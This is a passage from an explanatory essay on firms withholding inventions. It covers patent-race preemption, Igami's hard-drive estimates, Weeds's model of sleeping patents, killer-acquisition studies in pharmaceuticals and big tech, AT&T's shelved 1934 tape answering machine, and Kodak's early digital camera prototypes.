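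An incumbent that plans to shelve the invention would not be replacing its own profits, but uncertainty still makes blocking less attractive. Suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of getting the patent, and a research programme at Brook would lower that to 40 percent. Because the programme reduces the risk by 40 percentage points, it is worth at most 40 percent of $55 million, or $22 million. After paying for it, Brook would still face a 40 percent chance of losing the $55 million.

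Gilbert and Newbery published a reply in 1984. In the 2006 survey, Gilbert treats both points as limits on the theory, since preemption requires that the highest bidder almost certainly wins and that the entrant cannot bargain with the incumbent. He adds that a firm may be able to preempt its competitors if a head start gives it a distinct advantage in securing the exclusive right.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Gilbert and three other economists, explains why a head start matters so much. If past research has no effect on a firm's chance of making the discovery today, no firm can pull ahead, and preemption is impossible. If enough accumulated work is sure to produce the discovery, even a tiny lead can let one firm behave like a monopolist and still keep its rivals out.

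Most real research is somewhere between these extremes, so an incumbent that wants to block an invention is in a much stronger position once the invention exists. It can then buy the patent, or the firm that owns it, without relying on its own research to succeed.

### How strong is the replacement effect?

The best measurement comes from hard disk drives, where holding back went badly for many incumbents. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied drive makers between 1981 and 1998, when personal computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Firms already making the larger drives were slower than new firms to offer the smaller ones. This was typical of the industry. In a draft of the same paper, Igami (2013) looked across five generations of drives and found that only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next generation, and those that did were about two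 years behind the entrants.

The replacement effect could explain this gap, but so could bureaucracy, if large old firms find it harder to develop and launch new products. Preemption should have the opposite effect, because in this industry it meant launching the new product early to leave less room for entrants, rather than shelving it. To separate the three effects, Igami built a model of the industry from yearly records of every manufacturer. The model includes how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and what the drives cost to make. Igami then estimated what it cost incumbents and entrants to introduce the new drives, based on when each chose to do so.

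With the model in place, Igami could remove one influence at a time and see what happened to the gap. To remove the replacement effect, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms. One made the old drives, and the other was free to launch the new ones without caring about the old. The gap shrank by 57 percent. (The draft had put the figure at 51 percent.)

Without preemption, incumbents would have been even slower. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, report that 38 percent fewer incumbents adopted the smaller drives in the long run when Igami assumed that they ignored the effect of their own launch on potential entrants. Bureaucracy did not explain the slowness, since incumbents could introduce the new drives more cheaply than entrants could. In the draft, removing this cost advantage made the gap about five times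 as wide.

These percentages are not shares of a total, because the forces had opposing effects. Incumbents had lower costs and a strong reason to enter first, but they were still slower than entrants, mainly because the new drives would reduce sales of the old ones.

The 57 percent figure is more reliable than the 38 percent one. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that removing preemption from such a model is always tricky, because the firms must then hold mistaken beliefs about each other. They also caution against applying the results of such studies to other industries, since the results depend on the details of each industry.

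Incumbents in the disk industry had a reason to wait even though entrants were sure to launch, because buyers switched gradually. In the filter example, by contrast, the rival takes Brook's old sales at once. The larger drives remained the standard in desktop computers during the 1980s, so an incumbent that launched smaller drives early would have displaced its own sales of larger ones, which it could otherwise have kept for some years. Incumbents became more willing to launch as demand for the smaller drives took off. In the draft's estimates, the share of them adopting the new format peaked at 37 percent a year in the run-up to 1988, then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the smaller drives, which left little profit for another.

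Incumbents also couldn't have kept 3.5-inch drives off the market by buying control of the technology, because the format was part of an industry-wide plan and dozens of firms could build drives. In 1986 a Scottish company, Rodime, surprised the industry by obtaining a patent on the idea of a 3.5-inch drive. Several manufacturers paid it for licences, but an appeals court ruled against its claims in 1995 and 1996. The firms that made only 5.25-inch drives had disappeared by the turn of the century. Igami's study is therefore good evidence that the replacement effect delays incumbents, but it doesn't show that incumbents can suppress a technology that others can sell.

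### Waiting with no rival and no old product

The arguments so far depend on a rival or an old product. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert found that a pure monopolist would use an invention as soon as it had it, whereas firms competing for patents might leave some inventions unused for a time. This makes sense if the future is predictable, because a monopolist with no rivals has no reason to pay for research before it needs the result. But when the future is uncertain, even a firm with no rival to block may want to leave a finished invention unused.

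Suppose a company called Brook has patented a boat filter, and selling it would not affect Brook's other sales. A factory to make the filter would cost $100 million and would be useless for anything else. Within a year, Brook will know whether boat owners like the filter. The business is equally likely to be worth $180 million, if they do, or $40 million, if they don't. Building now would therefore make $10 million on average. If Brook instead waits a year and builds only if boat owners like the filter, it has an even chance of making $80 million and otherwise loses nothing. Waiting is worth $40 million on average, before subtracting a year's lost sales.

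This is the option value of waiting, which a firm gains by keeping the choice to launch later, when it knows more. It depends on the firm being unable to recover the cost of a launch. If Brook could resell the factory for what it had paid, it would lose nothing by building at once.

The value of waiting also depends on Brook having the market to itself. Suppose a rival might take the boat market during the year of waiting, and Brook could prevent this by launching first. If the chance of losing the market is above 75 percent, waiting is worth less than $10 million and Brook should build now.

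Weeds (1999), in *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing*, built a model of this kind for a firm that must decide both when to do research and when to launch. The firm has no rivals in research or in the market. The price its product would fetch varies randomly over time, and a launch is irreversible. Weeds calls the resulting unused patents "sleeping", and they also fit the newer sense of the term because the firm has nobody to block.

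The firm should launch only when the price reaches

β/(β − 1) × (w + rI), where β = ½(1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²)).

Here w is the running cost, r the interest rate, I the launch cost and σ the volatility of the price. The second part of the formula, w + rI, is the price at which the firm just covers its running costs and the interest on its investment. The first part is always greater than one and grows with volatility. In Weeds's main numerical example, the launch costs 10, the interest rate is 5 percent, there are no running costs and the volatility is 0.2. The break-even price is 0.5, but the firm should wait for 0.93. If the volatility doubles to 0.4, the firm should wait for about 1.65. A firm can therefore be right to leave a product unsold even when the price is well above its break-even price.

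In the model, a firm may pay for research before it is ready to use the result because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. If it waits for a good market before starting, it will probably miss some of the good years, but starting early ties up money in a patent that may sit idle. In the main example, the firm starts research only when the price reaches 1.08, which is above the launch price, so it would use any discovery at once. Above a volatility of about 0.355, the firm starts research at prices too low for a launch and may end up with a patent that it leaves unused. The same happens if discoveries are slow, which in Weeds's example means taking more than eight years on average.

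Leaving such a patent unused counts as withholding, although only as a delay.

Weeds was mainly interested in what happens if the law forces firms to use their patents, for example by letting competitors demand a licence for an unused one. The firm must then launch as soon as it discovers something. If the market is fairly stable, this changes nothing, because the firm would have launched at once anyway. In a volatile market, the firm protects itself by putting off the research until prices are higher. New products then reach the market sooner after their discovery, but firms discover them later. Forced use can also push a firm into an irreversible investment too early.

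This is a good argument against treating every unused patent as an abuse, and Weeds doesn't claim that firms never hold patents to shut out competitors. But the model leaves out the people who gain most from forced use when a firm holds back an invention to protect older sales. Brook's customers, for example, keep buying cartridges because Brook has shelved a better filter. In the model, the firm has no existing product, and each buyer wants exactly one unit whatever the price.

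Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the owner of an unused patent is waiting for better information or protecting an older product, but the two motives should lead to different behaviour later. A firm that is waiting should launch once demand for the new product proves strong enough. A firm that is protecting an older product may hold back even when it is sure of that demand, but should become willing to launch if the older product's sales collapse for reasons unrelated to the new one.

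## Do firms buy rival inventions to shut them down?

Some drug companies probably buy rival inventions to shut them down. The best-known study estimates that 5 to 7 percent of takeovers in the industry had this purpose. The evidence from technology companies is much less clear.

Questcor once had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug, sold as Acthar, for infantile spasms and other rare, serious conditions. In the mid-2000s, development of a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, began for the American market. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, later alleged that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly". *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses the case to introduce the term in its title, which means buying a firm to stop its project and prevent future competition.

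### Why pay for a project and then drop it?

Suppose a small company has a drug in trials. Finishing the trials will cost $80 million, and the drug has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it will earn $200 million, so finishing the trials is worth $20 million on average.

An incumbent already sells a similar drug. If it owned the new one too, a success would add only $120 million to its profits, because some patients would switch from the old drug (the replacement effect). An even chance of $120 million isn't worth $80 million, so the incumbent would stop the trials. But it would still like to own the project, because competition would cost it $90 million if the small company's drug succeeded. With an even chance of success, that is an expected loss of $45 million, which the incumbent can avoid by buying the project for a little over $20 million.

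Cunningham and colleagues' model works in the same way. The incumbent kills the project only if the remaining cost falls within a certain range, which is $60 million to $100 million in the example. It would finish cheaper trials itself, and nobody would finish more expensive ones. The incumbent would also continue the project if its experience raised the chance of success to 70 percent.

In the "acquisition for sleep" model by Persson, Norbäck and Olofsson, an incumbent may buy a finished process and shelve it if it saves little. Stricter patent protection makes such purchases less attractive because it raises the price, even though a patent is also what allows the buyer to shelve the invention safely.

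Suppose incumbents can partly copy a new process once an entrant starts using it. The entrant would earn $40 million, and one incumbent would pay up to $55 million to keep the entrant out. Now suppose a stricter law prevents the copying, so the entrant would earn $65 million. Entry would also hurt the incumbent more, but the incumbent bears only its own share of the industry's losses, so it might pay up to $60 million. That is less than the entrant would earn by entering, so the entrant would no longer sell.

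Incumbents may also compete to buy an invention they intend to use. In *Creative Destruction and Productive Preemptive Acquisitions* (2016), Norbäck, Persson and Svensson found that if an invention is good enough, this bidding drives the price above what the inventor could earn by entering the market. The prospect of a sale then encourages people to develop better inventions. Cunningham and colleagues accept that killer acquisitions could encourage invention too, provided sellers get a share of the profits the buyer is protecting. But they worry that these acquisitions would encourage drugs very similar to existing ones at the expense of truly new ones.

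### Following drugs through a takeover

To look for killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that tracks drugs from early research onwards. They followed 16,015 projects that 4,637 firms had started between 1989 and 2010, even when a project changed owners. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers looked for signs of activity in each year, such as a new patent application or a newly registered trial.

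A project overlapped with the buyer's portfolio if the buyer already had a drug, on the market or in development, that treated the same disease through the same mechanism. Two drugs for high blood pressure overlap if both block calcium channels, but not if only one does. About 22 percent of the projects went through a takeover, and nearly a quarter of those overlapped with the buyer's portfolio.

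Takeovers can disrupt research whatever the buyer's motive, so the researchers compared changes in activity in overlapping and non-overlapping projects. After a takeover, a project without overlap had about a 17.5 percent chance of showing some development in a given year. A project with overlap had a 13.4 percent chance, which is 4.1 percentage points, or 23.4 percent, lower. Before the takeovers, the two groups had developed at similar rates.

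The estimate's standard error is 1.9 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 points.

Overlapping projects were also 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no development after the takeover. The usual rate was about 71 percent, since most drug projects fail. When the researchers left out the projects that never resumed, the difference between overlapping and other projects disappeared, which suggests that buyers were ending projects rather than slowing them down.

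### Where the buyer has most to lose

If buyers are protecting their own drugs, they should kill more projects where those drugs face little competition, because they have more profit to lose there. Cunningham and colleagues found that development of overlapping projects fell by 6.5 percentage points, or 36 percent, in markets with few competing drugs, but did not fall in other markets. The difference between the two kinds of market was only weakly significant.

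Patent expiry should matter for a similar reason, because the old drug has little profit left to protect once cheap generic copies arrive. In one version of the analysis, overlapping projects were much more likely to continue if the buyer's own patent would expire in less than five years. But in another version, which adjusted less closely for the way each type of drug normally develops, the difference was negligible. Both versions relied on a fairly small sample, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on competition.

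The prices of the deals are also suspicious. In the United States, firms must notify the competition authorities of a planned takeover only if its value exceeds a threshold. Takeovers with overlap clustered just below this threshold, while those without overlap did not. Of the drugs bought just below it, 1.8 percent eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent of those bought just above it. The researchers found no such jump at a lower, made-up threshold they used for comparison. An innocent buyer might also want to avoid a review, but that would not easily explain why drugs bought just below the threshold reached the market so much less often.

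### Innocent explanations

A buyer may take over a company with several projects and continue only the best. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues looked separately at companies with a single drug. The drop was larger for these companies, at about 12 percentage points.

A buyer may also want the company's technology or staff rather than its drug. If buyers wanted the technology, their later drugs should resemble the one they bought, but those drugs were no more similar to it in chemical structure than the buyers' earlier drugs were. Buyers didn't seem to want the staff either. Only 22 percent of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and their patenting fell by about 30 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for those who went elsewhere.

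Buyers might simply have been picking up failing companies cheaply, but they paid no less for overlapping projects than for others.

Some of the damage may be accidental. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) reports that inventors were more likely to leave or stop inventing after a takeover, and suggests that most of this disruption is involuntary. Such disruption would explain the drop in overlapping projects only if it were worse when both firms worked on similar drugs, which is possible because two teams doing the same job are harder to combine.

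The tests also don't rule out that a buyer compares the new drug with its own and keeps the better one. Looking only at acquired companies with a single drug doesn't settle this, because the buyer still has its own drug to compare. Patients would lose a possible competing drug, though it might not have been very good.

### From a slowdown to a number of deals

Cunningham and colleagues reached their estimate of 5.3 to 7.4 percent by assuming that overlapping takeovers are of two kinds. In a killer acquisition the chance of further development is zero, and in any other it is 17.5 percent, the same as without overlap. For the average across overlapping takeovers to be 13.4 percent, 23.4 percent of them must be killer acquisitions. Since 22.7 percent of acquired projects overlapped, killer acquisitions make up 5.3 percent of all acquisitions. Replacing the 17.5 percent with 19.9 percent, the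 development rate for projects that nobody bought, gives 7.4 percent.

These figures imply 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year. The researchers call the estimate conservative because a buyer may do a little work on a drug before killing it. But the calculation assumes the entire shortfall is deliberate, and it can't show which buyers killed drugs on purpose.

### The European Commission's search for actual cases

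The European Commission commissioned a study to find out which deals were responsible. In the resulting report, *Ex-post evaluation*, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) searched public records of pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018. They included licences and research agreements as well as takeovers, and used a similar definition of overlap.

| Stage of the search | All deals | Takeovers |
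|---|---|---|
| Deals found | 6,315 | 490 |
| Enough information to analyse | 3,193 | 485 |
| Overlapping drug projects | 240 | 35 |
| An overlapping project later dropped | 183 | 28 |
| No clear technical or clinical reason | 92 | 19 |
| Still suspicious after closer checks | 89 | 17 |

The outcomes of 37 percent of the deals with overlap deserved further scrutiny, but Buccirossi and colleagues could not establish that any of the 89 was a killer acquisition. Public sources rarely showed how closely two drugs competed or what the company would have done without the deal. The researchers examined only about 55 percent of the 92 deals individually, and about 40 are still on the list because nobody has looked at them closely.

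Internal documents can show that a suspicious deal is not a concern. The Commission had already reviewed one of the suspicious takeovers, and the researchers understood that it had seen confidential data that removed the concern.

The 19 takeovers in the table's fifth row make up 3.8 percent of all the takeovers, close to the 3.4 percent implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures for projects that stopped for good. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues subtracted the rate at which similar projects stop anyway, whereas the 19 takeovers may include some whose projects would have stopped under any owner. Still, the suspicious takeovers tended to be in markets with few competitors, as the theory predicts. Buccirossi and colleagues also cite an earlier study for the Commission, which found that a project was more likely to end if it overlapped with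 one of the buyer's.

### Unfinished drugs and finished products

A drug in trials is not yet a working product, because nobody knows whether it is safe and effective. A buyer that stops the trials may never find out what it has given up. These studies are therefore more direct evidence that firms suppress development than that they withhold products. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if nobody could buy overlapping projects, about 13 more projects a year would stay in development, though most of those would probably fail later.

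The motive may also weaken once the product is finished. In their model, a firm with both drugs always earns more by selling both than by selling only the old one, so it would never shelve a drug that was ready and cost nothing to launch. The firm stops projects to save the remaining development costs. Brook's ten-year filter is different because each sale would replace years of more profitable cartridge sales.

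Apps and other software are more useful evidence here because many of them already work and have customers when a large company buys them. *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* (Gautier) reviews several studies of what happens next. In one, the largest technology companies discontinued half of the apps they had acquired from Google's app store. In another, buyers of software companies discontinued 57 percent of the products under their original brand names, and 80 percent when the buyer was one of the technology giants. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation* (Gautier and Maitry, 2024) covers purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft from 2015 to 2021 and also reports that most of the products disappeared.

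These rates are far higher than any estimate for killer acquisitions of drugs, but a product can disappear for harmless reasons. If Brook buys an app that warns of leaking pipes and adds the warnings to its own app, the old app disappears but customers can still get the warnings. Software companies are also more likely than drug companies to buy a start-up for its staff.

Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas (2023), in another paper called *Killer Acquisitions*, examined a small sample of digital mergers reviewed by the European Commission and found that none made the acquired company's products disappear. Mergers that attract a review are probably larger than most purchases of start-ups, which may explain the contrast. Barnett (2023), in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined*, criticises regulators for adopting the idea so quickly in digital markets and calls it "economic hyperbole".

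*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025), co-written by one of the researchers behind the original drug study, examined 1,200 acquisitions by major technology firms. Most of the start-ups had no patents. Those that did tended to work in areas where the buyer was already active, and this overlap would give the buyer a reason to kill a product. But innovation in these areas typically rose before the purchase, and it stayed high afterwards only if more acquisitions followed. The researchers conclude that the big firms were responding to trends in innovation rather than starting them. However, patents in a whole area of technology are a poor guide to the fate of one product, and a buyer could close a good app without changing the patent data.

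## Why did AT&T keep magnetic recording from telephone customers?

AT&T held back a working answering machine in the 1930s mainly because its managers feared that people would telephone less if someone might be recording them. It could do this because it controlled what customers attached to its lines. But AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, published the magnetic recording technology, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, sold a recorder that used it, so the popular story that the company hid the technology for sixty years is wrong.

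AT&T, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, ran most of the American telephone network through regional companies, which together formed the Bell System. The main study of the case is *Suppressing Innovation*, a 1993 article by the historian Mark Clark, who found a laboratory notebook and management memos in the company's archive.

### Tape instead of wire

Magnetic recording was more than thirty years old when Bell Labs took it up. In 1898 a Danish telephone engineer, Valdemar Poulsen, invented the telegraphone, which stored sound as a magnetic pattern on a moving steel wire. It could record telephone calls, but hardly anyone bought it. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995) puts the American manufacturer's total sales at no more than 170 wire machines and attributes the poor sales partly to bad management.

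Bell Labs decided to fund research on magnetic recording in 1930 and gave an engineer, Clarence Hickman, a telegraphone to start from. Its wire had to run at about six feet a second to produce usable sound. *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999) reproduces a letter in which Hickman recalled switching to thin steel tape, which gave much better recordings at about nine inches a second.

Replacing wire with flat tape helped because wire twists as it runs. According to Hickman, in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, engineers therefore had to set the two recording poles some distance apart along the wire. The magnetic field spread along the wire too, so the wire had to run fast to keep successive sounds from blurring together. A flat tape doesn't twist, so Hickman could put the poles directly opposite each other, one on each side, and magnetise the tape through its thickness of one or two thousandths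 of an inch. The field then spread much less, and the tape could run more slowly. Eight inches a second was often enough for speech. At sixteen inches a second, the tape captured frequencies up to 8,000 cycles a second, and half an hour of sound fitted on a coil nine inches across.

In 1934 Hickman built an answering machine around the tape. Wu writes in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* that it was about six feet tall. For six months, people who called Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. Saunders and Levine, summarising Clark's article, say the machine also did well in limited field tests. AT&T's management still abandoned commercial development.

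### What the managers feared

In 1930, before the machine existed, an AT&T executive wrote that a "reasonable probability" of a recorder at either end of a call "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Wu quotes another prediction from the memoranda, that recording would "change the whole nature of telephone conversations". Managers thought businessmen would stop negotiating by telephone for fear that a recording could later undo a written contract. They also expected people to avoid the telephone when discussing anything illegal or immoral. Wiretapping was legal at the time, so customers were already nervous about privacy.

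Even a few recorders could cost AT&T a lot of call revenue if callers couldn't tell which lines had them. In an invented example, one customer in a hundred rents an answering machine for $10 a month, and the average customer spends $5 a month on calls. For every hundred customers, AT&T collects $10 from the machine and $500 from calls, so a 2 percent drop in calling would cancel out the rent. AT&T would bear most of that loss because it carried most of the calls, while an independent manufacturer would bear none of it. A telephone monopoly could therefore sensibly worry about a small side effect that an outside firm would ignore.

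It is much less clear that people would have made fewer calls. The American Telegraphone Company claimed that AT&T stood to lose up to a third of its business, but American Telegraphone had failed to sell its own recorder and had a motive to blame someone else. An answering machine could also have brought in money by answering calls that would otherwise have gone unanswered. The managers feared secret recording, but a caller who leaves a message knows it is being recorded. AT&T could have offered a machine that only took messages, although customers would have had to trust that it did nothing else.

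### Control of the lines

AT&T would have achieved little by holding back its own machine if its customers could have bought one elsewhere. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* traces AT&T's rule on attachments to 1911. The rule forbade customers to connect any equipment that the telephone company had not supplied or specifically authorised. Other firms had phonograph-based answering machines from the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition limited sales to private telephone systems inside large companies.

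AT&T wrote this rule for reasons other than keeping out recorders, and it enforced the rule against far more harmless things. One was the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. AT&T even interpreted the rule as banning plastic covers on the directories in public telephone kiosks. Since AT&T banned a device that protected callers' privacy, it evidently had concerns besides privacy.

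Clark attributes the decision to the culture of the Bell System. Its managers believed that the company would prosper by providing excellent service to everybody, and that it could guarantee such service only by controlling every part of the network and everything attached to it. They were suspicious of any invention that might affect the service.

AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly also weakened its incentive to sell an answering machine. No rival network could win over its customers by offering one first. Regulators set its prices, so it could not be sure of keeping the profit from a popular new product. But a regulated company that lost calls could ask for higher prices, which should have made AT&T's managers less afraid of losing them. They were still very worried, which fits Clark's view that they were defending an idea of what the telephone was for, as well as its revenue. Saunders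 and Levine also mention the concern that moving into new markets would attract antitrust scrutiny. This would be a better reason for staying out of home recording than for shelving an answering machine, which was plainly telephone equipment.

The memoranda are good evidence that the fear of recording was sincere, because they were not written for the public. But the Bell companies made exceptions. *Telephone Recording Inquiry* (Roberts, 1983), a White House memo, includes a 1947 report by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate calls. According to the report, the Bell companies had about 3,600 devices in service that let a second person, usually a stenographer, listen to a call and take notes. They had also installed recorders for two newspapers, the first in 1936. When manufacturers of recorders pointed out that people could already listen in on calls, the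 Bell companies replied that small losses of privacy did not justify a larger one. Their reply was reasonable, since a recording is harder to deny than a stenographer's notes. Still, AT&T seems to have been more relaxed about recording when it supplied the equipment and chose the customer.

### How secret was the work?

Bell Labs engineers published work on magnetic recording in the 1930s, although Wu writes that AT&T ordered the lab to stop all research into magnetic storage and that Hickman's work was "suppressed and concealed for more than sixty years", until Clark found the notebook. Hickman described a magnetic recorder in Bell Labs' own magazine in 1933, and a colleague, R. F. Mallina, published a related article there in 1935. *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (1937) then gave the whole method in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, including the dimensions of the tape and advice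 on choosing the recording current, in enough detail for any competent engineer to learn from it.

The public could try the technology too. *Magnetic Recording Equipment* (Begun, 1949) describes a machine that Bell Labs built in 1936 to let people hear how they sounded on the telephone. The company took it to many exhibitions, including the New York World's Fair, where it also demonstrated a two-channel stereophonic recorder. In 1940 Western Electric brought out the Mirrophone, which recorded about a minute of speech on a loop of steel tape. It was used mainly for voice training and telephone weather announcements. By 1942, radio stations, drama groups and speech classes were using it (*Mirrorphone, 1942*).

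AT&T did conceal the answering machine and its reasons for dropping it. Hickman's 1937 paper lists several uses for magnetic recording but doesn't mention answering the telephone. Clark wrote that management had "hidden" the laboratory's successes, which may have started the idea of total secrecy. He charged more specifically that AT&T refused to develop magnetic recording for consumers and discouraged others from doing so. The first claim is well supported. The second is true of anything that connected to a telephone, but AT&T did not stop other firms from making recorders for other purposes. The Brush Development Company began building a steel-tape recorder, the Soundmirror, in 1939, and Begun, who worked there, calls it the first commercially successful magnetic recorder made in the United States.

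### Would anyone have bought it?

AT&T could legally put its own machine on its own lines, and its managers clearly decided not to. So whether they withheld a working technology depends on whether customers would have paid enough for it.

The recording itself was probably good enough. *New steel tone tape machine* (1936) reports that German broadcasters tested a steel-tape recorder made by the Lorenz company of Berlin and found it satisfactory. Its tape ran at 1.5 metres (about five feet) a second and was wider and thicker than Hickman's. Even at his faster speed, Hickman used less than a tenth as much steel per minute of sound, which must have helped keep down both cost and size.

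Reliability is harder to judge. Answering a telephone takes a good deal of machinery besides the recorder, and Begun wrote in 1949 that a Swiss machine, the Ipsophone, was the first to solve the technical problems satisfactorily. Begun knew Bell Labs' demonstration recorders but may never have heard of Hickman's answering machine. An American machine of about 1950, the Tele-Magnet, still had serious faults. In tests by an AT&T engineer, its recording wire broke several times, its arm could catch on a screw, and many messages from other exchanges were hard to understand. AT&T wanted the machine banned, but the wire also failed to rewind properly in the distributor's own demonstration. On the other hand, the distributor had taken four or five thousand messages on one machine, and three other users called it reliable.

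There was some demand for answering machines among businesses. Recording History's *AT&T's Response* explains that AT&T began letting customers forward their calls to live answering services in 1936. AT&T also leased the switchboards to those services. One manufacturer sold 1,477 telephone recorders in 39 foreign countries between 1930 and 1945. In the mid-1940s an American recorder cost between $280 and $950, too much for most households, and Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000) notes that the best models still cost $800 to $900 in the early 1970s. But AT&T could have rented out its machine, much as Haloid later leased its copier. The answering machine therefore probably had a small, profitable market among doctors, lawyers and other businesses, rather than a mass market in homes.

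### Which answering machine came first?

Writers give either 1951 or 1953 as the year answering machines reached the American market. The dates refer to different technologies, and 1953 is too late.

| Date | Machine | How it recorded | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1920s | Early commercial machines | Phonograph | Large firms with private telephone systems |
| 1934 | Hickman's machine | Steel tape | Nobody outside Bell's trials |
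| By 1950 | Tele-Magnet | Greeting on a phonograph record, messages on steel wire | Anyone, but the telephone company could cut off the line |
| 1951 | AT&T's Peatrophone | Two phonograph turntables | AT&T's customers |

Smithsonian magazine says that AT&T offered "the technology" to customers 17 years after the 1934 trial, but the machine it offered, the Peatrophone, used phonographs instead of magnetic recording. That was an odd choice, since AT&T's own laboratory had pioneered tape. Perhaps the company had neglected steel tape for too long, or turntables were cheaper.

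*Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* dates the first magnetic answering machines on the American market to 1953, but the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 46237* (1951) records that the distributor of the Tele-Magnet had already sold 38 of the machines in that state. The Tele-Magnet's maker had complained to the FCC about AT&T's rule on attachments as early as July 1949.

### How the ban ended

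The Second World War led to the use of recorders on thousands of telephone lines. The US Army's Signal Corps had supplied about 2,000 by 1945, and the Navy had more than 1,600. The Bell companies chose not to enforce their rule during the war. Soon after the war, three large manufacturers estimated that about 19,000 of their machines were in use. These machines recorded on cylinders, disks, belts or wires, so the dispute over recording calls involved more than magnetic tape.

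The FCC opened an inquiry in 1945. The Bell companies no longer opposed recorders outright, but they wanted a special operator to connect every call on a line with a recorder and announce that the call might be recorded. The FCC considered this too cumbersome and expensive. In 1947 it ruled that banning recorders on interstate calls was unlawful, and the following year it settled on a warning beep every 12 to 18 seconds.

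The beep addressed the fear in the 1930 memorandum, since callers would now know when someone was recording them. If privacy had been AT&T's only concern, it should then have accepted answering machines from any competent manufacturer. It launched its own in 1951 but kept fighting other firms' machines, now arguing that a faulty one could hold a line open and block further calls. In California, the Bell company threatened to disconnect people who used the Tele-Magnet. The state commission dismissed the distributor's complaint because it found the machine impractical, without deciding whether the rule on attachments was reasonable. The FCC case ended in 1954, largely in AT&T's favour, although states could still choose to allow the machines. Fear of recording may explain AT&T's decision in the 1930s, but by the 1950s the company was mainly defending its control of the network.

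Magnetic tape returned to the United States from Germany. The electrical company AEG showed its Magnetophon in Berlin in 1935, using magnetically coated plastic tape instead of solid steel. The Computer History Museum's *1935* says that the 1938 model sounded better than steel-tape machines and cost much less. In 1940 German engineers added a high-frequency current during recording. According to *Audio Technology in Berlin to 1943*, this produced a quality nobody had heard before. After the war an American engineer, Jack Mullin, took the Magnetophon home, demonstrated it, and worked with the singer Bing Crosby and the manufacturer Ampex. By then AT&T's steel tape was obsolete, and a 1956 antitrust settlement required the company to stay out of most businesses other than communications.

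The rule on attachments lasted longer. A federal appeals court ruled for the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In 1968 the FCC struck down the general ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked telephones to two-way radios. AT&T then required customers to connect their equipment through a protective device, and in 1974 it still required one for a battery-powered answering machine made by PhoneMate. The telephone companies' restrictions were gone by the 1980s. Between 1982 and 1986 the average price of an answering machine fell below $100, and sales quadrupled.

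## Did Kodak suppress the digital camera?

Kodak's managers turned down two digital cameras that the company's own engineers had built. They were right to reject the first, in 1975, because the prototype was far from good enough to sell. The second, rejected in 1989, worked well, and Kodak probably did withhold it from professional photographers, although it sold them a similar one two years later. Neither decision explains the company's bankruptcy in 2012, which had more to do with how little money anyone could make from digital photography compared with film.

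### A camera the size of a toaster

In 1974 Steven Sasson's supervisor at Kodak, Gareth Lloyd, asked the young electrical engineer to find out whether a charge-coupled device, a new kind of light-sensitive chip, had any practical use. According to Sasson (2019), the conversation lasted about 30 seconds. He had no budget beyond the chip, so he took a lens from a movie camera and borrowed most of the other parts from around the company. The finished camera weighed eight and a half pounds.

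The chip had 100 rows of 100 light-sensitive cells. After an exposure of a twentieth of a second, the camera turned the reading from each cell into a number and took 23 seconds to record the numbers on a cassette. Sasson then moved the cassette to a separate playback unit, which filled in extra lines between the 100 recorded ones and showed a black-and-white picture on a television set.

Sasson demonstrated the system to managers at more than a dozen meetings in 1976, under the tactless title "Filmless photography". In *We Had No Idea*, he recalls them asking why anyone would want to look at pictures on a television, how people would store them, and when consumers could have such a camera. He guessed 15 to 20 years. He had been comparing the camera to a $400 calculator and the playback unit to a $700 computer board from Apple. When one marketing manager added the two prices and asked why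 they were discussing an $1,100 way to take worse pictures than a $35 Instamatic, Sasson had no answer.

Some managers also worried about film. Sasson says there was "really violent" resistance on behalf of the photofinishers, the businesses that developed and printed customers' film, because his system didn't need them. When Lloyd asked the head of the division, Douglass Harvey, whether the work should continue, Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) recounts the exchange. The paper is a draft based on company records and interviews with 23 former Kodak executives and engineers.

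### Could Kodak have sold the prototype?

Harvey had a motive to suppress the camera, but in 1975 it was only a prototype and far from marketable. Vinokurova and Kapoor report in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025) that in the 1980s four-fifths of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50. Those cameras took pictures about as good as those from a digital camera with more than two million pixels, while Sasson's prototype had 10,000.

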